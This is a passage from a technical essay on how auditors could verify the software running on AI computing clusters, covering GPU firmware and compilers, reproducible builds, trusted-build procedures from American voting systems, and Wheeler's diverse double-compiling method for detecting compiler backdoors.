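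The signatures also make Microsoft part of the chain of trust, which an auditor might not expect on servers that run Linux. The secure-boot keys on the B200 include a Microsoft key that NVIDIA has signed with its own platform key, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*. NVIDIA's network cards also rely on a Microsoft certificate for the small program they supply when the server starts.

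Publishing a list of components is comparatively easy, and NVIDIA already does some of it. Its *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026) lists firmware versions for four server types. All four use the same firmware on one model of network card, but each has a different BIOS version. An auditor would have to approve four BIOS versions for a cluster that used all four types.

The list also goes out of date quickly. NVIDIA issued B200 firmware packages in March and July 2026, and the July package contained security updates for the GPU tray. An auditor who insists on the approved versions would leave known flaws in place. The auditor could avoid this by accepting every update automatically, but would then be approving code that nobody outside the vendor has examined. An inspection agreement would need a fast procedure for reviewing updates and a rule for what the cluster may run during the review.

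### AMD's open stack and Google's TPUs

AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in general-purpose AI chips, publishes much more. Its ROCm software includes open libraries for matrix multiplication and an open, LLVM-based compiler that compiles all the way to the chip's instructions. AMD also publishes manuals for the instruction sets of its data-centre GPUs. Its driver modules are part of the Linux kernel, so outside developers can review changes to them in public.

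An auditor of an AMD cluster can therefore rebuild the final compiler from source and compare its output with a published specification. Neither is possible with ptxas. This is a substantial gain for anyone whose main worry is the compiler. But AMD's GPU firmware is still mostly closed, and AMD signs it. The server around the GPU also has much the same management controllers, network cards and drives as any other.

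The upper layers of the software for TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, are open source. They include JAX and the general parts of XLA. The part that generates TPU instructions is in libtpu, a library that Google distributes only as a binary, and Google publishes no full instruction-set manual. Most TPUs are in data centres that Google runs, where customers cannot see the firmware.

The auditor has fewer organisations to deal with, because Google designs the chip, writes its compiler and usually operates the cluster. That could make disclosure simpler for a domestic regulator with legal powers over Google. But the auditor also loses a check available with NVIDIA hardware, where the vendor is normally separate from the operator and can confirm that the operator has installed genuine software.

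### Kernels compiled while the program runs

An auditor often cannot collect all the machine code before the cluster starts, because some of it does not exist yet.

A compiled CUDA program can contain several versions of the same kernel. One example from NVIDIA contains PTX and machine code for GPU versions 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6. An A100 is version 8.0, so it uses the stored machine code. An H100 is version 9.0, and none of the stored machine code runs on it, so the driver compiles the PTX when the program starts or first needs the kernel. The driver can cache the result for later runs.

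The approved file has the same hash on both machines, but the H100 is running instructions that were not in the file. A driver update can also change the compiler that produces those instructions. The approval should therefore cover the driver version and any cache of compiled kernels as well as the program.

nvcc can avoid this by building code for the exact GPU in the cluster and leaving out the PTX. That settles the matter only for kernels that exist when the operator builds the program. Triton normally generates kernels from Python code the first time the program calls them, and JAX and PyTorch's compiler work in a similar way. They can produce new code when an input has a size they haven't seen before, which is common in a service where some users send one line and others send a book.

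PyTorch and JAX can also compile models ahead of time, which would give the auditor a fixed set of files. The operator would have to choose the supported input sizes in advance and pad shorter inputs to fit. Padding wastes some computing, but an agreement could reasonably require ahead-of-time compilation, because otherwise the auditor must approve a compiler and everything it might produce.

### Automatic tuning

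Tuning adds a choice between kernels that do the same job. A matrix-multiplication kernel divides its output into rectangular tiles, and the fastest tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Triton's autotuner compiles several candidates, times them on the machine and keeps the fastest. PyTorch and XLA have similar features, and PyTorch can also tune AMD's libraries, so auditors face this choice of kernels in open-source software too.

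When two candidate kernels are almost equally fast, a small variation in timing can determine which one is chosen, so two identical servers may end up with different kernels. If a model has 50 tuned kernels with 20 candidates each, the auditor has 1,000 kernels to approve, and they can be combined in 20⁵⁰ ways.

The combinations matter because the kernels can give slightly different answers. Computers round each arithmetic step, so the order of additions can affect the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first, then adding 1, gives 1. Different tile sizes group the additions differently, so an auditor who re-runs declared work on another machine may see small differences even if the operator was honest.

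The operator can reduce this by tuning once, saving the choices and using them on every server. XLA has options for saving and reloading them. The saved choices then become part of the approved program, like its other settings.

Experimental Advanced Controls Files can also change how nvcc and NVIDIA's final compiler, ptxas, compile a specific workload. NVIDIA advises treating each file as specific to one kernel and one environment, and warns that using one may produce a program that runs incorrectly. In nvcc, they work only for Blackwell and later chips. If an operator uses these files, the inventory needs to list each one, because the same source and compiler can produce different machine code with and without the file.

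### What it would take to secure each layer

Baker and colleagues divide such a system into the auditor's own verification program, the operating system, the hypervisor, the firmware and the hardware. For each layer, they ask how its maker could disclose the design, how the auditor could confirm that the disclosed design is the real one, how both sides could test it for flaws, and how they could fix what they found.

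Baker and colleagues propose the same disclosure and testing options at every layer. The disclosure options are to use open-source components, publish the design, have a company the auditor trusts design and make the part, or disclose the design through technology that protects its secrets. They suggest that publication may harm vendors less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs. The testing options are ordinary test cases, attacks by hired experts, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Baker and colleagues rate all three testing options as technically ambitious if the auditor wants strong assurance.

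The layers differ most in how an auditor would confirm a design. For software, the auditor would use secure boot and a "secure compiler", neither of which is rated ambitious. The rating for secure boot holds only if the firmware and hardware below it are already sound. The rating for the compiler is more surprising, since NVIDIA's final compiler is closed and no certified alternative exists. For firmware, the auditor would need to combine the software and hardware methods. For hardware, the auditor would take a random sample of chips, remove their layers one at a time, scan them under a microscope and compare the circuits with the disclosed design, or else watch the factory make the chips.

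Flaws are also harder to repair in the lower layers of the system. A patch can fix a software flaw, but some of the firmware a chip runs first is set during manufacture and can't be updated. If the hardware itself is flawed, the only remedy may be to stop using the chip or verify its work by other means. Baker and colleagues expect the whole effort to be slow and expensive, particularly if operators have to replace much of their hardware.

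The need is greatest when the operator runs the hardware and the auditor doesn't trust the suppliers it came from, as with on-chip verification in a rival's data centre. An auditor that relies on its own monitoring devices can buy them from suppliers it trusts.

### A smaller operating system and hypervisor

Baker and colleagues think that an auditor could get a trustworthy operating system and hypervisor for this purpose, although Linux looks like a poor candidate. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny.

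A hypervisor divides one computer into several virtual machines and keeps them apart, even if the operating system inside one of them is compromised. Cloud companies depend on that separation, so researchers have studied hypervisors closely. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code. Baker and colleagues interviewed a security expert who was confident that a hypervisor such as KVM would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

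The operating system could also be much smaller than ordinary Linux. A machine that only runs approved AI workloads doesn't need a graphical desktop or drivers for thousands of unrelated devices, and it can use simpler software for sharing resources. It might be possible to formally verify a system that small. One precedent is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved its implementation correct in 2009. Baker and colleagues say this could have come decades earlier, but secure operating systems have received limited funding, at least partly because companies often face only low penalties for poor security. They expect money to be easier to find here because the same system would help protect valuable model weights from theft.

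The argument is persuasive for the hypervisor's own code, but the line counts understate how much code an auditor must trust. KVM is part of Linux and uses the Linux kernel to manage memory and schedule work, so an auditor cannot approve its tens of thousands of lines in isolation. A specialised system could drop most drivers, but it would have to keep the GPU driver, which is one of the largest. On NVIDIA hardware, that means keeping the open modules, the closed application-side code and the GSP firmware.

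Baker and colleagues acknowledge that extra security may slow the machines down. It could also work against another of their six layers of verification, because a foreign intelligence service would have more trouble breaking into the cluster to watch it.

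## Rebuilding approved code and comparing the result

Once auditors have an inventory of the software, they can check whether its binaries came from the source they read. The most direct way is to rebuild the program on machines the operator doesn't control and compare the new binary with the operator's. This works only if the build is reproducible. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the usual definition, that anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies.

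### From source to matching hashes

The auditor first specifies the exact inputs, mostly by their hashes. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 characters. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same number, so two auditors can confirm that they hold the same program by comparing 64 characters. Git, which most projects use to track their source code, has traditionally labelled each version with an older hash, SHA-1. Researchers have made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an auditor should record a SHA-256 hash as well.

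A serving program may also depend on hundreds of other packages. A version number doesn't identify a package securely, because whoever runs the download server could put a different file under the same number. The auditor therefore lists a hash for every dependency and sets the build to stop if a file doesn't match its hash.

The auditor also has to hold the build environment constant, including the compiler, its settings and the operating system's libraries. Nix, a free package manager, builds each package in a sandbox that contains only the declared inputs. It names the output's folder with a hash of those inputs, so changing any input changes the name. This part of the job is nearly solved. *Nix* (2026) reports that Nix recreated 99.99% of the build environments in a test of more than seven million packages.

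At least two parties then build the program separately. They should use different machines, in different places, with different people in charge, because a match means little if one intruder could have tampered with every build. If the hashes of their results match, the comparison is over in seconds. If not, a tool such as diffoscope unpacks both files, including archives inside archives, and shows where they differ. Somebody then has to find the cause, because until then the auditor cannot tell whether the difference is innocent or the result of an attack.

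### Why honest builds differ

Most mismatches come from unintended inputs. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, describes how the developers of Go, Google's programming language, tracked these down in their own compiler over several years. The most common was the current time. The Linux kernel also records who built it and on which computer, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* explains how to override both.

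| Cause | How it changes the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tools write the current date into files and archives | Use a fixed date stored with the source |
| File order | Different systems list the files in a folder in different orders | Sort the list first |
| Paths | Debugging information includes the folder where the build ran | Remove the folder name or substitute a standard one |
| Users and machines | Tools record the account and computer that ran the build | Set both to fixed values |
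| Parallel work | Tasks running side by side finish in a different order each time | Sort the results before writing them |
| Random identifiers | Some compilers invent a unique label for each file | Derive the label from the file's name |
| Local hardware and tools | The build adapts itself to the machine it runs on | Specify the target machine explicitly |

Many mismatches don't fit a known category. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) analysed 86,317 packages that had failed to match. The four causes they could detect automatically were dates, environment variables, build identifiers and details of the build machine, which together explained only 19.7% of the failures. Dates appeared in 14.8%. Levsen's list of common reasons mostly repeats the word "timestamps" and ends with a warning that there might be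 backdoors among the rest.

Some differences between builds are unavoidable. Apple's computers run Go only if it carries an approved signature, which outsiders can't reproduce because Google keeps the signing key secret. Cox's team therefore wrote a program that removes the signatures before comparing the files. Andrew Ayer, a developer outside Google who reused that code for *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), admitted that he had no idea what it did or whether it could also remove a backdoor. He later learned enough about the file format to be confident in the code.

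*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) goes much further and proposes rules for deciding when two different Python packages are equivalent. Its tool accepts 60.2% to 78.9% of rebuilds made from equivalent source, depending on the rebuilding software, although fewer than one in five match exactly. But each rule makes the checker ignore some kind of difference, and an attacker who knows the rules will look for ways to hide malicious changes in those differences. Requiring exact matches, with a few exceptions that the auditor fully understands, is safer.

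### How much software rebuilds identically

The Linux distribution Debian has worked on reproducibility for more than a decade. In May 2026 Levsen reported matches for 97.2% of packages in its next release, forky, on ordinary 64-bit PCs, and 95.6% in the current release, trixie. His system recreates the conditions of Debian's original build. A tougher test, which varies those conditions, gives 95.4% for forky, according to Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates much of this work. The easier test matters to auditors for the same reason that Gevers (2026), a member of Debian's release team, argues it matters to users: it shows whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they actually run.

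Debian now blocks new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing packages that stop being reproducible, as Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026). Developers can still ask for exceptions. Levsen calls reaching 100% reproducibility a political decision, not a technical one.

Nixpkgs, the package collection for Nix, is larger and less strict. Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% built successfully. Between 69% and 91% matched the original binary, and the share trended upward. According to a June 2026 report from Reproducible Builds, the same researchers have since found that up to 93% matched in 2024.

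Malka and colleagues exclude one snapshot from that range. In June 2020 the share of matching Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6%, because of an update to pip, the standard Python installer. The mismatches didn't come from an attack, but an auditor would have had great trouble finding a malicious one among thousands of them.

Results are far worse for software whose developers never planned for rebuilding. Dietrich and White studied popular releases from PyPI, the public site for Python packages, and found that only 15.4% of rebuilds from one tool and 19.1% from another were identical to the published version. They excluded 1,731 releases with compiled components, which neither tool builds. Many important AI packages have such components. For containers, which bundle a program with most of the system it needs, Oreofe Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub projects. Only 56% produced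 a container, and 2.7% of those were identical when rebuilt without changes to the build setup, according to Reproducible Builds (2026).

Python packages in Nixpkgs had recovered to a 98% match rate by April 2023, so Python itself doesn't prevent matching rebuilds. Nix controlled both the original build and the rebuild, whereas developers upload packages to PyPI from many different setups. An auditor should therefore require a controlled build from the start, because reconstructing one afterwards is much harder.

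Since Go 1.21, released in 2023, the only input that affects the Go toolchain is its source code. Google builds every release on a Linux machine and a Windows machine, and publishes it only if the results are identical. By October 2025, Ayer had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains published since Go 1.21, for every processor and operating system that Go supports.

### PyTorch, CUDA and inference servers

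At least one version of PyTorch can be rebuilt bit for bit. Debian's package of PyTorch 2.6.0 passed a reproducibility test on 15 March 2025, according to Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* page. That package runs on ordinary processors and has no CUDA support.

A single mismatch can take a lot of work to explain. In September 2021, two build farms belonging to GNU Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, produced different binaries of PyTorch 1.9.0. GNU Guix's *python-pytorch is not reproducible* (2021) records the investigation. Only one file differed, but it was 165 MiB and diffoscope took "forever" on it, so a developer compared just the readable text in the two copies. He found that the same functions had different numbers in their names. The cause was a small code generator that stored names in a type of Python collection with no fixed order, not parallel tasks numbering the functions in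 a different order each time, as he had suspected. Another contributor replaced the collection with one that keeps its order, and the fix was applied five weeks after the first report. The difference was harmless, but nobody could have determined that from the hashes alone.

Rebuilding software that uses CUDA soon involves closed files. Debian has a separate CUDA build of PyTorch, which Zhou (2025) placed outside the distribution's main section because building it requires non-free software. Levsen's rebuilds cover only the main section and non-free firmware, so Debian's high percentages leave out the version of PyTorch that a cluster of NVIDIA chips would use.

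NVIDIA's compiler doesn't always give the same output twice, either. In the forum thread *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a user of CUDA 12.6 reported that nvcc produced a file with a different checksum whenever he recompiled unchanged code. This happened because nvcc generated a new internal name each time for anonymous namespaces, a C++ feature that keeps names private to one file. Without them, the build was repeatable. The user filed a bug report, and an auditor could also ban the feature from approved code.

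Auditors can hash NVIDIA's closed files and make every builder use the same copies, and the finished programs may then match. But builders can only copy a closed library such as cuBLAS, and two builders who run the same ptxas learn nothing about what it does. A certificate should list which files the auditors built from source and which they only copied. Auditors could build much more from source on AMD hardware, since its compiler and main libraries are open.

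Inference servers raise the same problem. vLLM (2026) runs most of its 266 automated test jobs in one container image with fixed dependencies, which makes the tests consistent but doesn't show that an outsider could rebuild the image. Confer, a privacy-focused AI service, comes closer to what an auditor needs by publishing instructions for building a system image that contains Ubuntu Linux, NVIDIA's drivers and vLLM. Confer says that third parties can reproduce the image in full, but the closed parts of the drivers go into it as precompiled files, so nobody outside NVIDIA could rebuild every layer of such a server from source.

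### The trusted build in American voting systems

American election officials use a version of this procedure, although for much smaller programs. Before the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, certifies a voting system, the manufacturer must document a "trusted build". An accredited test laboratory performs the build, and the manufacturer may watch.

EAC's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* describes how a laboratory compiles voting software from manufacturer's source code that it has reviewed. After the review, the laboratory completely erases a computer by a government-approved method and sets up the build environment on it. Before compiling, it checks the hashes of the source files to make sure they are the ones it reviewed. It hashes the resulting executables and installation media, installs the software on the voting hardware, and hashes every installed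 file. The laboratory then tests that exact configuration.

The laboratory gets commercial software, such as the operating system, from outside suppliers and checks it against their published hashes. Compilers are checked in much the same way. VotingWorks' *Hash/Checksum Verification of Dependencies* says that the company's build system verifies every third-party tool against a known hash, checksum or digital signature. The laboratory still has to trust each tool's supplier.

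According to the EAC, the manufacturer provides tools that election officials can use in the field to confirm that a machine has the certified software. The laboratory also deposits the source, its hashes, the executables and a detailed description of the build environment in an EAC repository. Anyone investigating a machine years later can consult these records.

An AI auditor could copy most of this. The rule that lets the manufacturer watch would suit an operator who worries about leaks. The EAC's laboratory rules also allow trusted builds on the manufacturer's premises, according to an EAC notice, so an operator's secret source code might never have to leave its building.

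The procedure's main weakness is that it relies on one build by one laboratory, which both sides have to trust. The United States and China would be unlikely to agree on one. They could instead each bring a machine to the same room, build from the same source and compare hashes. Neither would then have to trust the other's machine, although the operator would need to make sure the auditor's machine didn't leave with a copy of the source.

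### Recertifying after an update

vLLM typically releases a new version every few weeks, and PyTorch every few months. Packaging changes can come even faster. Debian accepted four revisions of its CUDA package for PyTorch 2.6.0 between 26 February and 11 April 2025, according to Debian's *News for package pytorch-cuda*. PyTorch's own version number stayed the same throughout, but an auditor who approves binaries by hash would have had to approve each revision.

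There is no public estimate of what this would cost for an AI cluster, but the rebuilding itself looks cheap. Malka and colleagues' builds took a total of 14,296 hours, about 73 seconds each. At that rate, one machine could rebuild 1,000 packages in about 20 hours. PyTorch takes far longer to build than the average package, but even a small agency could afford the computers.

Staff would cost more. If a new release changes 20,000 lines and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, reading the changes takes 100 hours. At Debian's match rate, staff would also have to explain about 30 mismatches for every 1,000 packages. An auditor would need a permanent team to approve every release of one serving program.

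Auditors can save some of this work by using hashes to skip packages whose inputs haven't changed. But after a change to the compiler or a basic library, they have to rebuild everything that depends on it. The simplest way to reduce the work is to approve fewer versions, perhaps two a year, and review urgent security fixes separately as small patches. The EAC similarly handles security patches and replacements for discontinued hardware through change orders, according to *Election Code Voting Systems* (2023). AI companies would probably resist a slow schedule more than voting-machine makers do, because new serving software often lets the same chips handle more users.

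Auditors would also need to be able to recheck old approvals. For *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Only 83% still built, and 94% of those matched, according to a July 2026 summary by Reproducible Builds. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the build failures. An auditor can prevent most such failures by storing a copy of every dependency when approving the code, which costs very little.

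### What a match proves

A match shows that the builders' tools turn the same source into the same binary. This is good evidence that the build server was not compromised. If SolarWinds' software had been reproducible, a rebuild anywhere else would have exposed the attack, because the altered source file existed only on the company's server.

People disagree about whether reproducible builds would have caught the XZ backdoor. Builders who all started from the altered release archive would have reported a match. Others argue that the release archive is itself built from the repository, and somebody should have tried to reproduce it.

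The counterargument is right, but someone would still have had to notice that the resulting mismatch mattered. Archives often differ from repositories for innocent reasons. Dietrich and White note that Python's source archives frequently contain a rewritten configuration file. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to match 2,984 Python packages to the exact repository versions they came from. Reproducible Builds reported in July 2026 that version labels worked for 85%, but auditors would have had to examine more than 10 million repository changes to match the rest. Comparing file contents instead cut this to under 65,000.

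An AI auditor can avoid much of the problem by building from the repository version it reviewed and refusing release archives. But an attacker more patient than Jia Tan could put the script in the repository too. Every build would then match, and only a person reading the source could find the backdoor.

Auditors also need to know that they all received the same source. Ayer points out that Google could send a backdoored copy to him alone. He therefore publishes the hash of every source archive he builds, so others can compare it with the hash of their own copy.

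Cox claims that matching builds prove that a binary contains no backdoor or other change that is not in the source. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues write that correctly implemented reproducible builds ensure that a binary corresponds to its source. Both claims depend on a compiler that has not been tampered with. If every builder uses a compiler altered like Thompson's, they will all produce the same altered binary and the hashes will match.

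Adding builders doesn't solve this. Debian users can already try a tool that installs a package only if enough independent rebuilders have reproduced it, and *Lila* (2026) describes a system for pooling such reports from many Nix users. Suppose an attacker has a probability *p* of controlling each of *n* builders, independently, and a probability *q* of having altered the compiler they share. The chance that a malicious binary passes is then

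*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ

With three builders and *p* at 1%, *p*ⁿ is one in a million. But if *q* is one in a thousand, the total is still about one in a thousand, and a hundred more builders would barely change it. To reduce *q*, at least one of the builders has to use a different compiler.

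## Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Two builders who use different compilers will almost never get the same binary, even when everyone is honest, because compilers arrange machine code differently. The hashes wouldn't match, and the auditor would learn nothing from the mismatch. Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem by adding another compilation and comparing the results after it.

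The method works because two different binaries can behave identically. If two working C compilers each compile a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, the two files will differ, but both will print 4. When the program is itself a compiler, its output is another binary. An auditor can therefore build one compiler with two unrelated compilers, then use both resulting binaries to compile the same source. If neither binary contains anything hidden, their outputs should match bit for bit.

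The programmer Henry Spencer suggested checking a compiler with a second compiler in a very short posting in 1998. In 2004 a contributor to the mailing list for GCC, the main open-source compiler on Linux, wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." David A. Wheeler developed the idea in a 2005 paper, which covered only compilers that build themselves, and removed that restriction in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). He found no public evidence that anyone had tried the idea before his 2005 paper.

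### The two compilations

Wheeler's notation has five main symbols:

- *cA* is the compiler binary under test.
- *sA* is the source code that *cA* supposedly came from.
- *cP* is the parent, the compiler binary that supposedly built *cA*. It is often an older version of the same compiler.
- *sP* is the parent's source code.
- *cT* is the second compiler, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler.

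The auditor first repeats the official build, in which *cP* compiles *sA*, and checks that the result is identical to *cA*. Wheeler compares this regeneration check to the control in an experiment. If the two differ, the auditor has probably missed a setting or an input and should find it before going on. A match proves little, because an altered compiler like Thompson's also reproduces itself.

The auditor then compiles twice:

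stage1 = compile(*sP*, *cT*)

stage2 = compile(*sA*, stage1)

The second compiler builds a new copy of the parent compiler from source, and that copy builds the compiler under test. The auditor then compares the result, stage2, bit by bit with *cA*, the existing executable of the compiler under test.

Suppose a company uses version 4 of a compiler to build version 5, which it then distributes. The table shows two tests with invented four-character hashes, one of a clean version 5 and one of a version 5 that inherited hidden code from an altered version 4.

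| Step | Honest compiler | Altered compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Parent binary, *cP* (version 4) | 3e5f | 91e0 |
| Binary under test, *cA* (version 5) | 7c41 | d8a6 |
| Regeneration check: *cP* compiles *sA* | 7c41 | d8a6 |
| Stage1: *cT* compiles *sP* | b092 | b092 |
| Stage2: stage1 compiles *sA* | 7c41 | 7c41 |
| Does stage2 match *cA*? | Yes | No |

The altered version 4 passes the regeneration check because it puts the addition back in, but it fails the final comparison because it had no part in building stage2. The hash of stage1 matches neither copy of version 4, as expected, because a different compiler produced stage1.

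Even a trustworthy second compiler, *cT*, may be too slow to replace the suspect one, or may support only part of the language. Wheeler also points out that an auditor who switched to *cT* would have to trust it completely instead. When *cT* serves as a check, an attacker has to alter both compilers.

### The theorem and what it assumes

Wheeler used the program Prover9 to find formal proofs about the method, and a separate program to check every step. The main theorem is that if stage2 and *cA* are identical, *cA* does exactly what its source code, *sA*, specifies.

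If *cT* translates *sP* accurately, then stage1 does what *sP* specifies. If *sP* also describes a compiler that can translate *sA* accurately, then stage1 translates *sA* accurately, and stage2 does what *sA* specifies. If *cA* is identical to stage2, it also does what *sA* specifies.

A further theorem shows that stage2 and *cA* must match if the official build happened as described and the parent compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. A mismatch therefore proves that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. It doesn't prove that *cA* is malicious, because somebody might have built a harmless binary with a different compiler or added unused bytes to the end of it.

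If the parent isn't deterministic, an honest compiler can fail the test. That wastes the auditor's time but doesn't produce false assurance, because the main theorem doesn't rely on determinism. The parent has to be deterministic only while it compiles *sA*, and the second compiler and the compiler under test can both vary their output.

The auditor can't run the test without both *sA* and *sP*. The second compiler must also support any non-standard language features *sP* uses, so that it can compile *sP*. An auditor may be able to adapt the source first, but then has to trust whoever or whatever adapts it.

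The check can wrongly clear a compiler if the second compiler has the same hidden behaviour. The second compiler could insert the hidden code into stage1, which would carry it into stage2. The final comparison would then show a match, and the auditor would see no sign of a problem.

A compromised operating system could also undermine the test by showing the auditor a clean copy of *cA* while running a different one. Wheeler suggests shutting the suspect machine down, reading its storage directly and running the test on an isolated computer. An auditor who distrusts the assembler, linker or operating system can also count them as part of "the compiler" and rebuild them in the same test, although this requires much more source code.

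These demands are much weaker than requiring a flawless second compiler. An auditor only needs grounds to believe that no bug or backdoor in *cT* affects this one test. *cT* may still have other bugs, and it may even insert backdoors into other programs.

A match also doesn't show that the source is free of unwanted behaviour. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2, which quietly added calls for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling typically wouldn't detect such behaviour if the compiler's source specifies it, because the compiler then corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read *sA* and *sP*.

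Auditors can also miss malicious code if they read the source of only some versions of a compiler. In what Wheeler calls a pop-up attack, somebody adds self-copying code to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. If version 2 builds version 3, the code survives in version 3's binary, and an auditor who reads the source of versions 1 and 3 finds nothing. The safest defence is to test every release before using it to compile anything. This would add to the already considerable work of recertifying an AI cluster's software after updates.

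### Tests on tcc, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler. He built a chain of three tcc versions, starting with GCC, and then used GCC again as the second compiler. The results didn't match.

After much effort, Wheeler traced the mismatch to two harmless causes. One was a bug in how tcc converted 8-bit numbers to 32 bits. It made a tcc that had compiled itself use longer versions of some machine instructions than a tcc built by GCC, although the instructions had the same effect. The other was that tcc stored some numbers in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, so the contents of the remaining two depended on the surrounding software. Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, and the compiler and its library then matched exactly.

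This test showed that the procedure works and can reveal two stray bytes. It was weak evidence that tcc was clean, because GCC was used both to start the original chain and to check it.

To test the method against a known attack, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately altered. Both compiled an ordinary program properly and could reproduce themselves from the correct source, but they produced different output for a particular login program. Using another Lisp system as the second compiler, Wheeler got an exact match for the correct compiler and a mismatch for the altered one. A line-by-line comparison showed that the altered binary checked for the login program, which there is no legitimate reason for a compiler to do.

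GCC was much harder to test. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher tried to test the GCC binary in Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about the build for anyone to repeat it easily. An engineer at Red Hat, Fedora's sponsor, helped but couldn't solve the problem. Wheeler therefore built a fresh binary of GCC 3.0.4 and tested that with Intel's C compiler, icc. He chose an old version of GCC partly because icc couldn't easily compile several newer ones.

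He still had to reproduce details such as the name of the folder where the original build ran, because GCC included it in the binary. He then found that GCC's build process copied one library from the previous stage instead of rebuilding everything at each stage as documented, so the finished compiler contained code generated by two compilers. Once he forced GCC to rebuild the library, every file matched.

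The GCC test is the best evidence that the method works on a large compiler. But Wheeler treated the assembler, linker, standard C library and operating system as outside the test. If one of those shared tools had added the same code to both builds, the builds could still have matched. He also tested a binary he had just made, so the result doesn't show that the copies of GCC other people were using were clean.

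### GNU Mes, OCaml and Rust

GNU Mes is a small C compiler that developers use early in building a whole operating system from source. At a 2019 meeting in Marrakesh, participants built Mes on three Linux distributions, Guix, Nix and Debian, with three major versions of GCC, then used each result to build Mes again. The second builds all produced the same binary, according to Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019). Later work produced the same binary with tcc.

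In *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!*, Wheeler (2020) was delighted with the rebuild but noted that the compilers weren't as diverse as one might like. Three of the four were versions of GCC, and the distributions shared other components, including the Linux kernel. The Mes developers planned to try Microsoft's compiler and Clang, the C compiler from the LLVM project. As of September 2026, Wheeler's page still described greater diversity as a hope.

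In the forum thread *Compiler reproducibility and OCaml*, one participant reported that the developers of Camlboot, a project for building the OCaml compiler from source, had used diverse double-compiling to confirm the integrity of version 4.07. Another objected that the check couldn't rule out all tampering, because Camlboot relied on an already compiled Scheme system and on the computer's linker and operating system.

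Rust is more relevant to AI clusters, because programmers are writing Nova, the newer Linux driver for NVIDIA chips, in it. Rust's official compiler, rustc, is normally built with an earlier rustc, but mrustc, an independent compiler written in C++, can also build it. For everyday use, mrustc would be a poor choice, because it has what its developer calls "terrible error messages" and lacks the borrow checker, which rejects Rust programs that handle memory unsafely. But the borrow checker doesn't affect the machine code, as Steve Klabnik explained in a comment on LWN's *Progress toward a GCC-based Rust compiler* (2023). Since rustc's source has already passed the official checker, mrustc can compile it without one.

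People disagree about how well the two routes match. In project notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, the mrustc developer describes the process as tested and validated, and repeatable for versions after 1.19.0. A participant in *Pre-PEP*, a discussion about using Rust in Python, said that both routes give identical binaries, which is enough to rule out Thompson's attack. Klabnik knew of one exact match but wasn't sure whether it always happened. In *Compile rustc entirely from sources, no binaries*, a developer reported that the then-latest rustc, built with mrustc, didn't yet match the official release.

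Some of these reports may be compatible, since two builds on one machine can match each other and still differ from a release that the Rust project built elsewhere. An auditor could use one of the matching builds instead of the official download. But this requires rustc to build reproducibly, and Debian's package of version 1.85.0 failed a reproducibility test in August 2025, according to Reproducible Builds' *rustc*. A match also wouldn't show that the compiler that built mrustc is trustworthy. A commenter on LWN's *Compiling Rust with GCC* (2022) acknowledged this and suggested checking that compiler in the same way.

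The tools are still developing. In May 2025 the newest rustc that mrustc could build was 1.74.0, and Gentoo, another Linux distribution, has since packaged a version for 1.90.0. There is less evidence that anyone uses diverse double-compiling as a routine check. In November 2023 the researcher Martin Monperrus was still asking a mailing list for a readily usable version for GCC. The 2026 work that Wheeler's page lists as related takes a different approach to the same problem, building a C toolchain from a small starting program.

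### Whether two compilers can fail together

A well-known experiment gives reason to doubt calculations that assume separately written compilers are independent, as an auditor might hope. Under that assumption, if each of two compilers had one chance in a thousand of carrying a particular hidden addition, both would carry it only one time in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) examined the idea that several versions of a program can make a system more reliable by voting on each answer. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on them. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

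Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where a system must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently, and that subjective arguments for it aren't strong enough either.

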